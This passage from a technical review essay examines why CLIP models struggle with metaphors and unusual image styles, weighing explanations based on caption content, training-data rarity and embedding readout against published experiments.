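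Suppose, for example, that many photographs show a dog in a lonely setting. 90% of their captions name only the dog, 2% name only the loneliness, and 8% name neither. Let the image embedding have a weight *a* on a "dog" direction and *b* on a "lonely" direction at right angles to it. The embedding has length one, so a² + b² = 1. A caption that names the dog has similarity *a* with the image, a caption that names the loneliness has similarity *b*, and the others have similarity 0. The average similarity is

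$$0.90\,a+0.02\,b$$

The average similarity is largest, at 0.90, when the weights on the dog (a) and the loneliness (b) are in the same ratio as 0.90 and 0.02, which gives a ≈ 0.9998 and b ≈ 0.022. With equal weights (0.71 each), it would be only 0.65. So training would nearly erase the loneliness from the embedding, even though all these photographs show it.

If the text encoder gives equal weight to both ideas in the metaphor "loneliness is a stray dog", a picture of a cheerful dog has a similarity of 0.71 × 0.9998 ≈ 0.71 with the text. A picture of a lonely street with no dog has a similarity of 0.71 × 0.022 ≈ 0.016, and a picture of a cheerful street has 0. CLIP would rank the lonely street above an unrelated picture but far below the literal dog, which is the pattern Yosef and colleagues found with idioms and metaphors. If the image encoder gave objects and moods equal weight, the cheerful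 dog and the lonely street would tie at 0.50.

The example exaggerates the effect because it only counts how well each image matches its own caption. Training also pushes each image away from the other captions in the batch. When a batch contains several dogs and one caption mentions loneliness, some weight on mood helps match that caption to the right dog. The real weight on mood is probably larger than 0.022, though still small if captions rarely mention it.

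The text encoder has an easier task because whatever the caption mentions is probably in the image, so the encoder can represent the whole caption. The theory therefore predicts a stronger bias in the image encoder than in the text encoder, and Schrodi and colleagues found this.

### Tests with digits, cut captions and word counts

In Schrodi and colleagues' theory, CLIP favours objects over attributes because a caption is more likely to mention an object when the image contains it. Word frequency doesn't explain the preference. They counted lists of object and attribute words in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, and found that the attribute words were more common. For example, among 1,000 photographs, 50 might show a dog and 800 might show something white. If 45 captions mention the dog and 80 mention the white thing, "white" is the more common word. But captions mention the dog in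 90% of the photographs that show one, and white in only 10%, so the image encoder gains more by representing the dog.

To measure the bias itself, they compared how much sharing an object and sharing an attribute each raise the similarity of two images:

$$\text{MOAD}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s^{+}_{\text{obj}}-s^{-}_{\text{obj}}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s^{+}_{\text{att}}-s^{-}_{\text{att}}\right)$$

Here s⁺ is the average similarity between images that share an object (or attribute), and s⁻ is the average similarity between images that don't. If sharing an object raises the average similarity from 0.50 to 0.80, and sharing an attribute raises it from 0.55 to 0.60, the measure is (0.30 − 0.05)/2 = 0.125. A positive value means a bias towards objects.

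Schrodi and colleagues then trained small CLIP models on handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. The digit served as the object. Each caption listed the digit and one to five of the attributes, as in "yellow-swelling-9", while the images stayed the same throughout. As the captions included more attributes, the bias towards the digit shrank and the models' accuracy rose.

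In another version, a different feature, such as the colour or the thickness, appeared in every caption, along with one of the others chosen at random. Each model became biased towards the feature its captions always named. This is the best evidence for the theory, because only the captions changed and the bias changed with them.

Incomplete captions explain only part of the bias. When each digit word was as common overall as each attribute word, but only the digit appeared in every caption, the measure of bias was between 0.34 and 0.41, depending on embedding size. When every caption named every feature, it was still between 0.14 and 0.22. The remaining bias toward the digit may come from the way the digit shapes the whole image.

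In a test on real data, Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on CC12M, one with full captions, one with a random half of each caption, and one with a random quarter. Each shortened caption was an unbroken run of words from the original. Retrieval was worse with half captions than with full ones. Shorter captions also widened the "modality gap", a tendency of CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings to lie in separate regions. They argue that missing information limits how close an image can get to its own caption, so training lowers the loss by pushing images and texts apart instead.

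This test supports less of the argument than the digits do. Schrodi and colleagues used the cut captions to study retrieval and the modality gap, not the object bias. The gap probably doesn't cause figurative queries to fail, because closing it after training doesn't help. In one experiment, they shifted CLIP's embeddings for single concepts until the average similarity between the text and image versions rose from 0.39 to 0.86, but accuracy at naming adjectives stayed at 19.7%. Comparing full captions with cut ones also doesn't test whether literal wording does harm, because the cut captions are still literal.

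### Object bias and accuracy on attributes

Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 CLIP-type models and found no clear relation between object bias and accuracy on attributes. If object bias were the main problem, models with less of it should have been more accurate. Models that were better at naming objects also tended to be better at naming attributes. Models trained on more data had less object bias on average, but among these models the bias didn't predict accuracy on attributes.

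CLIP is worse at identifying attributes than objects. On a dataset of 245 kinds of object in various states, described by 115 adjectives, one CLIP model named the right object 45% of the time and the right adjective 19%. Part of this gap comes from the test, since several adjectives can fit the same picture and only one counts as correct.

This result is a serious problem for the idea that reducing object bias would improve CLIP generally, but perhaps less of a problem for the idea that it would help with figurative language. In the attribute test, the candidate texts differ only in the adjective, as in "an image of a wet object" and "an image of a dry object". The object in the picture adds roughly the same amount to the similarity of every candidate, so a strong response to it does little harm. When one of the candidate pictures is a literal distractor, the effect doesn't cancel out, because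 only that picture shows the object. Object bias could therefore do a lot of harm on idioms even if it hardly matters for adjectives.

That is still a conjecture. The attributes in these tests were adjectives and specific states of shoes, not moods or associations, and none of Schrodi and colleagues' experiments used poetry or metaphor. The experiments show that captions can determine what an image encoder favours, but not whether this accounts for CLIP's errors on "Thought is a vulture".

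### More literal captions can help

Santurkar and colleagues found that some kinds of literal caption are better for CLIP than ordinary web text. They trained CLIP-style models on three datasets. The first was COCO, a set of everyday photographs captioned by crowd workers who were told to describe only the important parts of the picture. The second was Conceptual Captions, and the third was YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs with their owners' titles. YFCC's captions are the least descriptive of the three because people on Flickr seldom restate what anyone can see in the picture.

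Santurkar and colleagues compared the image encoders by freezing them, training a simple classifier on top for each of 12 tasks, and averaging the results. The tasks were mostly naming things such as aircraft, flowers, food and pets. One image-caption pair from COCO was about as useful for training as two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC. When a captioning model rewrote 100,000 captions from either web dataset, models trained on the new captions did as well as one trained on COCO, so the difference came from the captions rather than the pictures.

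They also built artificial COCO captions from lists of the objects in each image, to separate the effect of leaving objects out from the effect of varying the wording. Captions that named every object, using the same word for each kind of object, gave an average accuracy of 59.2%. Leaving out some of the objects lowered it to 57.7%, and also varying the words lowered it to 56.6%. With both changes in place, training on several different captions per image instead of one raised accuracy to 58.9%. So omissions lower accuracy somewhat even when captions are purely literal, and using several incomplete captions per image can recover most of the lost accuracy.

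The effect of varied wording counts against adding figurative captions. Metaphors use unusual wording and often don't name what the picture shows. More such captions would probably lower accuracy on these tasks unless the model is also trained on plain captions of the same images.

Yanuka and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They scored a caption's concreteness by generating an image from it, captioning that image, and measuring how much of the original meaning the new caption preserved. They combined this score with one from a similar test that used CLIP's text embedding in place of the image, and trained a small language model to predict the combined score. They then kept the 100,000 pairs with the most concrete captions out of 8 million from LAION and trained a two-encoder model on them, starting from pretrained encoders.

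Given a COCO caption, this model ranked the right photograph first 14.4% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a model trained on a random selection and 2.1% for one trained on the pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. Filtering by CLIP similarity may have done worse than random selection because CLIP gives higher scores to images with the caption's words written in them.

Both studies count against the claim that web captions are too literal, at least for ordinary uses. Neither tested figurative language, though, and their benchmarks favor literal description. COCO's captions, for example, are the kind of text that a concreteness filter keeps. A model trained on the most literal captions could therefore do better on these benchmarks but worse on poems. Yanuka and colleagues note that abstract captions may contain useful information that their filter discards.

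### CLIP's preference for concrete words

The wording of a text also affects CLIP's scores after training. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) used a benchmark of plain sentences such as "girl sits on grass". Each sentence comes with an image that fits and one in which the subject, verb or object differs. CLIP gave both images higher scores when the words that fit both were more concrete, and the wrong image's score rose faster. Castro and colleagues conclude that CLIP is likely to score a wrong text above the right one if the wrong text has more concrete words.

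This conclusion goes slightly beyond what the test showed, because the test kept each sentence the same and changed only the image. It is most relevant when CLIP must choose among texts for one image, as with the advertisements in Akula and colleagues' study. When CLIP must choose among photographs for one poem, the poem's wording is the same for every photograph, so concrete words can do harm only by bringing the scores of right and wrong photographs closer together.

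Caption length also affects CLIP's scores. Castro and colleagues found that six-word sentences paired with the wrong image often scored about as high as three-word sentences paired with the right one. A brief metaphor could therefore score lower than a longer literal caption partly because it is shorter. Words that are common in LAION captions also raised scores, but by about the same amount for right and wrong images, so they hardly changed how well CLIP told them apart.

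*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) describes a method for estimating how much each word in a sentence contributes to CLIP's similarity score. For one web image and its caption, the most important words were "cowboy", "horses" and "desert", in that order. This is a single example, but it fits the idea that the names of visible things account for most of the score.

### Moods and genres that CLIP does recognise

If captions taught CLIP only about visible objects, it should be poor at recognising anything cultural or emotional. Bielawski, Van De Cruys and colleagues (2022) expected the opposite in *When does CLIP generalize better than unimodal models?*, because people wrote many of CLIP's captions for other people to read. They compared CLIP's image encoder with two trained on labelled photographs: a standard ResNet-50, and BiT-M, which was trained on more categories. The encoders were tested on classifying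 tweets as positive, neutral or negative from their pictures, and on identifying the genres of books from their covers and films from their posters.

| Image encoder | Tweet sentiment (% correct) | Book genre (% correct) | Book genre, text masked (% correct) | Film genre (F1) | Film genre, text masked (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 63.1 | 53.8 | 33.0 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| BiT-M | 60.0 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
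| ResNet-50 | 55.2 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that drops for both missed and wrongly assigned genres. CLIP led on every task, though only slightly on tweets. Much of its lead on book covers came from reading the words on them. When Bielawski and colleagues masked the text, CLIP's lead over BiT-M fell from 24 percentage points to 8. Their masking missed some of the text, so part of the remaining lead may also come from reading.

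CLIP's text encoder also did well, scoring 0.40 from film titles alone, against 0.32 for the better of two versions of BERT, a language model trained only on text. All the scores fell on films released after OpenAI announced CLIP, but CLIP's encoders stayed ahead, so memorised posters and titles can't explain all of their advantage.

These results make the strongest version of the omission claim hard to defend, since CLIP learned features during training that go with romance, horror or children's books. Captions may still have helped it learn them. A shop listing may well mention that a book is a thriller, and people write the genre beside a book cover much more often than they write "shelter" beside a picture of a tree. The test was also easier in one respect than matching a poem to a photograph, because Bielawski and colleagues trained a new classifier on labelled examples for each task.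 That classifier could pick out faint traces of genre or mood that CLIP's own similarity score might give almost no weight.

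## The view that distant domains are too rare in the training data

Another explanation is that CLIP does well on what its training data covers and badly on the rest. The web has many photographs of saxophones and probably few doodles of them, which would explain why CLIP recognises the photographs much more often. Short or literal captions can't easily explain this gap, because a photograph and a doodle of a saxophone can have the same caption. If the scarcity of doodles is the main problem, adding captioned doodles to the training data would help CLIP recognise them a lot more often, while rewriting the captions of photographs would help little.

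For unfamiliar text, this view overlaps with the previous one, because saying that captions are rarely figurative is the same as saying that figurative captions are rare. The two views differ most clearly on unfamiliar images, and most of the evidence comes from such images.

### What makes CLIP robust

CLIP loses less accuracy on unfamiliar images than earlier models do. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points, while CLIP loses about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible reasons for this smaller drop: the size of the training set, its source, the use of language in training, the use of prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss.

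Models that are better on ordinary photographs also tend to be better on unfamiliar images. Fang and colleagues therefore used a measure called effective robustness, which subtracts the accuracy one would expect from a model's ImageNet score:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is a curve fitted to models trained on ImageNet. If such models typically score 48% on the shifted images when they score 60% on ImageNet, a model that scores 60% on ImageNet and 54% on the shifted images has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

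To test the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on these images and texts with CLIP's training method, and another on the same images with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

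They also tried the reverse, using CLIP-style data with almost no language. They trained an image encoder on only the pictures from 15 million Flickr image-text pairs, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so most of the robustness came from the pictures.

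The other possible explanations for CLIP's robustness also failed. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which rules out the size of the training set. Varying the prompts in more than a hundred ways added no real robustness, and neither did training with contrastive losses on ImageNet images alone.

Captions still affect accuracy. The model trained on full Flickr text scored 31.5% on ImageNet, but the score rose to 50.5% when Fang and colleagues replaced the text with templates containing the class name. Effective robustness is designed to exclude this kind of improvement. Fang and colleagues also used only object names as candidate texts, so their tests provide little evidence about poems.

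### Counting concepts

"The source of the data" is a vague explanation. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) made it more specific by counting how often each concept appeared in CLIP models' training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests, including class names like "tench", activities like "brushing teeth", and nouns from test captions and prompts.

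For each concept, they searched for training captions that contained every word in its name. They also gave an image-tagging model a written description of the concept and ran the model on the training pictures. They counted a pair only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the picture. They did this for four datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs and compared the counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models trained on those datasets.

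Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the count went up tenfold. With n for the number of matching pairs,

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\,\log_{10} n$$

where a and b depend on the model and its training data. The same pattern appeared in retrieval, with different prompts, and with counts based only on captions or only on pictures. It also held after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

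The table gives average classification accuracy, in percent, for concepts with different counts.

| Training data and model | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC-3M, RN50 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| CC-12M, RN50 | 12.9 | 21.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 | 50.4 |
| YFCC-15M, RN50 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 34.3 | 40.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/32 | 47.4 | 46.4 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
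| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

If one concept is 100 times rarer than another, its log₁₀ n is lower by 2, so the formula predicts that its accuracy will be lower by 2b, however common the other concept is. For the smaller LAION model, accuracy falls from 65.0% in the last column to 50.5% in the 10–100 column, a drop of 14.5 points, or about 7 for each factor of ten. For the CC-3M model, the drop is 24 points.

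Making up the loss would require collecting far more data. A concept with 50 examples would need about 5,000 to gain the 14.5 points, and even a 10-point gain would take about 24 times as many. The formula is only approximate, though. The smaller LAION model gains 4, 5 and 9 points over the three successive steps, so its accuracy rises faster among the more common concepts.

Some concepts with a count of zero in the table may still have appeared in the training data. Both LAION models do slightly better on these concepts than on those with 1 to 10 examples, which would be odd if the zero-count concepts were absent. Udandarao and colleagues note that their counts miss some examples, partly because they set the tagging model to avoid false matches. With LAION's 400 million pairs, a zero probably often means that a few examples went undetected. CC-3M has less than 1% as many pairs, so its zeros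 are more likely to be correct, and accuracy on those concepts is only 5%.

### Rarity and other differences between concepts

The number of examples of a concept also can't be the only thing that matters. A ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M scored 57% on concepts with 10 to 100 examples, while the same kind of model trained on CC-3M scored 39% on concepts with 1,000 to 10,000. The LAION model may have learned much of what it needed from related concepts, for example by learning about a rare warbler from pictures of other small birds.

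Udandarao and colleagues then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, with 130,000 pictures from the web. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 45.3% on it and 75.5% on ImageNet, a gap of about 30 points. A larger model trained on other web data scored 67.3% and 83.4%, a gap of about 16 points.

Many of these concepts, such as the prairie warbler, the eastern hog-nosed snake and the Airbus A310, would be difficult even if they were common, because they look very much like other things on the list. Rare concepts tend to be narrow, so part of the relation between count and accuracy may come from how hard the concepts are to tell apart. The tests with synthetic data and with similar images removed don't settle this, because they used the same concepts. Varying the number of examples of each concept while keeping the rest of the data fixed would be more convincing.

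Word counts alone can also mislead, as the comparison of objects and attributes in LAION-2B showed.

### New combinations of familiar objects

Even if CLIP has seen every object in a poem, it may never have seen them together. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested whether this matters for ordinary photographs. They used the same counting method to find test captions whose objects had each appeared in the training data, but never all in the same image-text pair. Depending on the training set, 17 to 44% of the captions were like this.

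When searching for the photograph that matched a caption, the models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. The best guide to their success was the geometric mean of the objects' separate counts. For a caption with two objects, that is

$$f_{\text{avg}}=\sqrt{f(o_1)\,f(o_2)}$$

If one object has a million examples and the other has 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, far below the ordinary average of about 500,000. So one rare object can make the whole caption difficult, while an unfamiliar combination of common objects usually doesn't. Some combinations counted as new may have been in the training data without being detected, for the same reason that some zero counts are wrong.

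Wiedemer and colleagues motivate the formula by imagining a search engine that finds all pictures that show the first object and then keeps those that also show the second. This search works for "a dog on a surfboard". It would fail for "thought is a vulture", because no picture shows a thought, and the best picture for the metaphor may not show a vulture.

### Controlled mixtures of styles

Comparing common and rare concepts can't fully separate rarity from difficulty, so it helps to change the training data deliberately. Kempf and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on about half a million captioned photographs plus DomainNet images in different styles. They wrote simple captions for the DomainNet images, such as "a sketch of a banana". They tested the models on 15 kinds of object, including bananas, saxophones and traffic lights, and the models had to choose among all 345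 DomainNet class names.

In the table, each column is a separate test on one style, and the scores are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quick drawings | Sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost only photographs | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the four other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
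| All styles, but none of the 15 objects in the tested style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| All styles, with the 15 objects in the tested style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Adding other styles to the training data, but no sketches, raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. It also helped with clip art, but hardly at all with paintings or infographics. The added styles have to be related to the one being tested. Adding clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while adding infographics and quick drawings had little effect or lowered it slightly.

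Training on sketches of some objects can make a model worse at recognizing sketches of others. When the training data included sketches of the other 330 objects, accuracy on the 15 tested ones was 28.1%, slightly below the 30.1% without any sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to match every sketch to one of those 330 objects. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of things that weren't among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%, about 70% of the way from the photographs-only score to the 44.3% reached with sketches of the tested objects.

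Classifiers trained on class labels instead of captions also did better when the training data had more styles. When the tested style was left out of that data, they scored 30.8% on clip art and 27.4% on sketches, close to CLIP's 27.4% and 30.1%. This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of images matters more for robustness than the use of language.

These experiments are much better evidence of cause and effect than the concept counts, because the researchers controlled each model's training data. But the models are small, and similar experiments with CC-3M and CC-12M as the main source of photographs gave smaller gains, probably because the added styles were a smaller share of the data and because those datasets already contain some drawings.

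### Why quick drawings stay hard

OpenAI's CLIP has the same weakness. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts*, tested its ViT-B/16 version on DomainNet without further training. As in Feng and colleagues' test, it did well on photographs (83.4%) and very badly on quick drawings (13.8%). It scored 47.1% on infographics, the next hardest style. Fine-tuning on the other styles raises the score on quick drawings by only a few points.

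Kempf and colleagues' results count against the idea that a doodle of a few strokes doesn't contain enough information. Once their model had seen quick drawings of the tested objects, it named 51.5% of new drawings of them correctly, a higher share than in any other style they tested. DomainNet has over three times as many quick drawings as pieces of clip art, which probably helped, but the model couldn't have scored that high if most of the drawings were illegible.

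The model couldn't apply what it had learned from quick drawings to other objects. After training on quick drawings of the other 330 objects, it recognised about half of new drawings of those objects but only 1.7% of drawings of the 15 it hadn't seen in this style. Having seen photographs, clip art and sketches of saxophones, for example, barely helped it recognise a quick drawing of one.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were the problem. About half of the captions for quick drawings named the style, as in "a doodle of a cat", which might lead the model to group all doodles together. They retrained the model with captions that never mentioned the style. The embeddings of quick drawings moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen objects was still only 0.7%.

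They then examined which neurons in the image encoder contributed most to recognising each object in each style, and how those neurons were connected. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks of neurons for quick drawings had a similarity of 0.218 to those for other styles, while the average for the remaining styles was 0.268. Kempf and colleagues conclude that CLIP processes quick drawings too separately for its knowledge of other styles to carry over. This is plausible, but the difference is modest and they didn't intervene to make the processing more similar. Quick drawings lack texture, shading and most detail, which could cause both the separate processing and the low accuracy.

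If this is right, photographs and paintings are a poor substitute for doodles, though a fairly small number of doodles might help a lot. As Kempf and colleagues gradually added doodles of the tested objects, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of their number, so the first ones helped most.

The low score suggests that OpenAI's training data contained few doodles, or that the doodles covered few kinds of object, but none of this shows how many there were.

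### Removing similar images and removing whole styles

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the training images that most resembled a test and found that the score fell only slightly. If coverage were so important, the score should have fallen a lot.

They started with 200 million LAION images, after removing duplicates, and added the ImageNet training photographs. For each test image, they used a CLIP image encoder to find the most similar ImageNet photograph, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that photograph was. For ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's objects, this removed 8.3 million images, or about 4% of the data.

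A CLIP model trained on the remaining data scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. A model trained on ImageNet alone would be expected to score about 14%, based on its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The original CLIP model beat that by 36 points, and the close matches accounted for only about 5 of them. Deleting the images most similar to any of six test sets, 12.4 million in all, lowered the score only slightly further, to 44.1%.

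The deletion removed individual images but left the style in the training data, so the result is weaker evidence against the rarity view than it looks. A sketch of a dog would be removed if it resembled a test sketch of a dog, but sketches of many other things would remain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that CLIP could learn about sketches from sketches of cats, learn about dogs from photographs, and then combine the two.

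Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, ambiguous or "renditions", meaning sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. They then used classifiers trained on most of these labels to sort the rest of the 200 million images. Renditions made up between 8% and 14% of the data, depending on how strict the classifiers were. Even after 12.4 million images were deleted from the dataset in the 2023 experiment, at least 6.4% of those left, more than 11 million images, were renditions.

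To keep the styles separate, they used only images that the classifiers were very confident about. This left 57 million natural images, nearly all photographs, and 16 million renditions. They also removed images in the wrong style from the test sets. They then trained CLIP models on different mixtures of natural images and renditions, all of the same total size, and tested them on photographs and renditions.

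| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in that renditions replaced some of the natural images. Adding more natural images didn't close the gap. Models trained only on natural images reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random LAION images on most of the rendition tests, whether they were trained on 4 million images or 57 million.

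The two results are compatible. CLIP needs training sketches of a good variety of things, but they don't have to be near-copies of the test sketches or even show the same objects. Kempf and colleagues interpret the 2023 result this way, and their experiment with sketches of other objects supports that interpretation. Quick drawings are the exception, since in their models even doodles of 330 objects weren't enough to help with the other 15.

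The last two rows also suggest that a style doesn't have to be very common. Renditions were 23% of the mixed dataset and probably 8 to 14% of the random one, yet the scores on renditions differ by only about 1 point. The random dataset also had many ambiguous images, such as photographs with large drawn elements, which may have helped. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them.

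### Whether the same holds for metaphors

Everything so far concerns objects and visual styles. The poem test uses ordinary Flickr photographs, so a shortage of unusual images can't be why CLIP does poorly on it. If rarity is the cause, either the text must be rare or the connection between the text and what the photograph suggests must be.

It isn't obvious how to count such connections. Wiedemer and colleagues say that their method works only for tangible objects and can't reliably count even actions or styles. A program could search for captions with the exact phrase "thought is a vulture", but it would probably find none. To find captions that use vultures to say something about thinking, it would have to interpret the metaphor.

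The number of times "vulture" appears in the training data could be a misleading guide to how well CLIP handles metaphors that use the word. A model that has seen more captioned vultures should match the word more strongly to pictures of vultures, and choosing such literal pictures was CLIP's usual mistake in Yosef and colleagues' tests. Accuracy on metaphors and idioms might therefore fall as the objects they name become more common, whereas Udandarao and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary concepts rises. Checking this would take little more than combining existing word counts with existing test results, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

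The closest recent work is about text alone. *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to detect whether a verb is used metaphorically. The model's F1 score was 0.82 on verbs it had seen during fine-tuning and 0.67 on verbs it hadn't, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Among the unseen verbs, it did no better on common ones than on rare ones.

That is only a weak reason not to assume that the curve for objects also applies to figurative language. Detecting a metaphor is a different task from finding a picture that conveys it, and a verb's overall frequency includes its literal uses, so a common verb may still be rare as a metaphor.

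## The view that CLIP holds the information but reads out the wrong part

CLIP's vector for a photograph might encode its lonely mood, yet CLIP might still fail to match the photograph to a poem about loneliness. CLIP compares the same photograph vector with every text, whether the text names an object, an action or a mood. If the vector mostly represents the object and only slightly the mood, the mood may hardly affect the similarity score. CLIP's poor results would then come from the comparison, which could be fixed without changing either encoder. Changing the comparison would not help if the vector didn't encode the mood at all.

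### One vector for every question

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) treats zero-shot classification as a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. A "probe" is also a small classifier on top of the frozen model, but it learns its weights from labelled examples, so the two can give different answers from the same image vector.

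Suppose a photograph of a lonely dog has a weight of 0.95 on a "dog" direction and 0.30 on a "lonely" direction (invented numbers). The text "dog" gets a similarity of 0.95 and "lonely" gets 0.30, so CLIP picks "dog". If cheerful dogs have a weight of 0 on the "lonely" direction, a probe can separate the two kinds of photograph perfectly by checking whether that weight exceeds 0.15. In the earlier example of captions that seldom mention loneliness, the weight was only 0.022. A probe could still use a weight that small if unrelated differences between photographs changed it by less. This view is therefore compatible with the one about captions, since captions may determine how small the weight is and the method of comparison determines whether a small weight affects the result.

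A strong response to the dog does little harm if the only candidate texts are "lonely" and "cheerful". It does more harm when the candidate texts describe different aspects of the picture, or when some candidate pictures are literal distractors.

*FocalLens* (Hsieh, Vasu and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect with simple pictures of four shapes in four colours. Given one picture, CLIP's image encoder had to rank the others by similarity. The rankings were scored by mean average precision, which is 100 when every match comes before every non-match. CLIP scored 99 when a match had to have the same colour and shape, 90 when only shape counted, and 57 when only colour did. An encoder that put the exact matches first and ranked everything else at random would score about 51 on colour, so colour had very little influence beyond the exact matches. But the embedding must contain the colour, because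 otherwise CLIP couldn't have found the exact matches so reliably.

Hsieh and colleagues then changed the encoder to take a question along with the image, and fine-tuned it on about 150,000 examples of images with instructions and answers. Its score rose to 87 on colour and 94 on shape. *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (Kawarada, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives similar flexibility without training. The method prompts a large vision-language model to describe an image in one word for a given aspect, such as colour or genre, and uses the model's internal vector at that point as the embedding. It does better than CLIP at finding images that are alike in the chosen aspect.

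### Photographs with several correct labels

Menon and colleagues tested how CLIP ranks candidate texts that describe different aspects of a photograph. They used photographs from OpenImages, a public collection of about 9 million images, for which people had labelled objects, actions or visible words. One photograph shows a large building, someone standing and the word "note", so "building", "stand" and "note" are all correct, but CLIP scored "stand" highest. They compared two kinds of label at a time, on sets of about 8,600 to 175,000 photographs.

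Across a whole set of photographs, CLIP chose each kind of label about half the time, but for any single photograph its scores usually favoured one kind strongly. Menon and colleagues call this "task bias". CLIP's choices were often hard to understand, as when it picked small lettering in a large scene or an obscure object beside an obvious action. Position may explain some of these choices, since Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* that CLIP-type models focus too much on the centre of an image.

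The piling up of scores at the extremes may look more dramatic than it is, because Menon and colleagues plotted normalised scores. If they used CLIP's usual scaling, with γ at 100, a similarity difference of just 0.03 becomes a preference of 95% to 5%. The label words also matter, because some may score higher than others with almost any image. When Menon and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the preferred kind of label from the image embedding alone, it was right about 72% of the time, compared with 54 to 55% for always naming the more frequent outcome. So the preference depends partly, but not entirely, on the image embedding.

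The obvious remedy is to specify the task in the text. Menon and colleagues put "This is a photo of text which reads" before the labels for written words, "This is a photo of someone who is" for actions, and "This is a photo of a" for objects. They also tried a "visual prompt" on the image side. Its most effective form is a single learned vector that enters the image encoder along with the image patches. The vector is the same for every image, and CLIP's own weights stay frozen. The table gives the results for both remedies.

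| Labels in competition | Intended label | Chosen without a visual prompt (%) | Change after rewording the text (%) | Chosen with a learned visual prompt (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object and written word | Object | 50.3 | −9.2 | 99.5 |
| Object and written word | Written word | 49.7 | +11.0 | 99.2 |
| Object and action | Object | 48.7 | −37.5 | 100 |
| Object and action | Action | 51.3 | +29.6 | 100 |
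| Action and written word | Action | 43.7 | +7.3 | 100 |
| Action and written word | Written word | 56.3 | +14.7 | 100 |

Rewording the text helped with actions and written words but made results worse both times it was tried on objects. Rewording can change only the text embeddings, while the visual prompt changes the image embedding. One pass through the training photographs was enough to learn the visual prompt.

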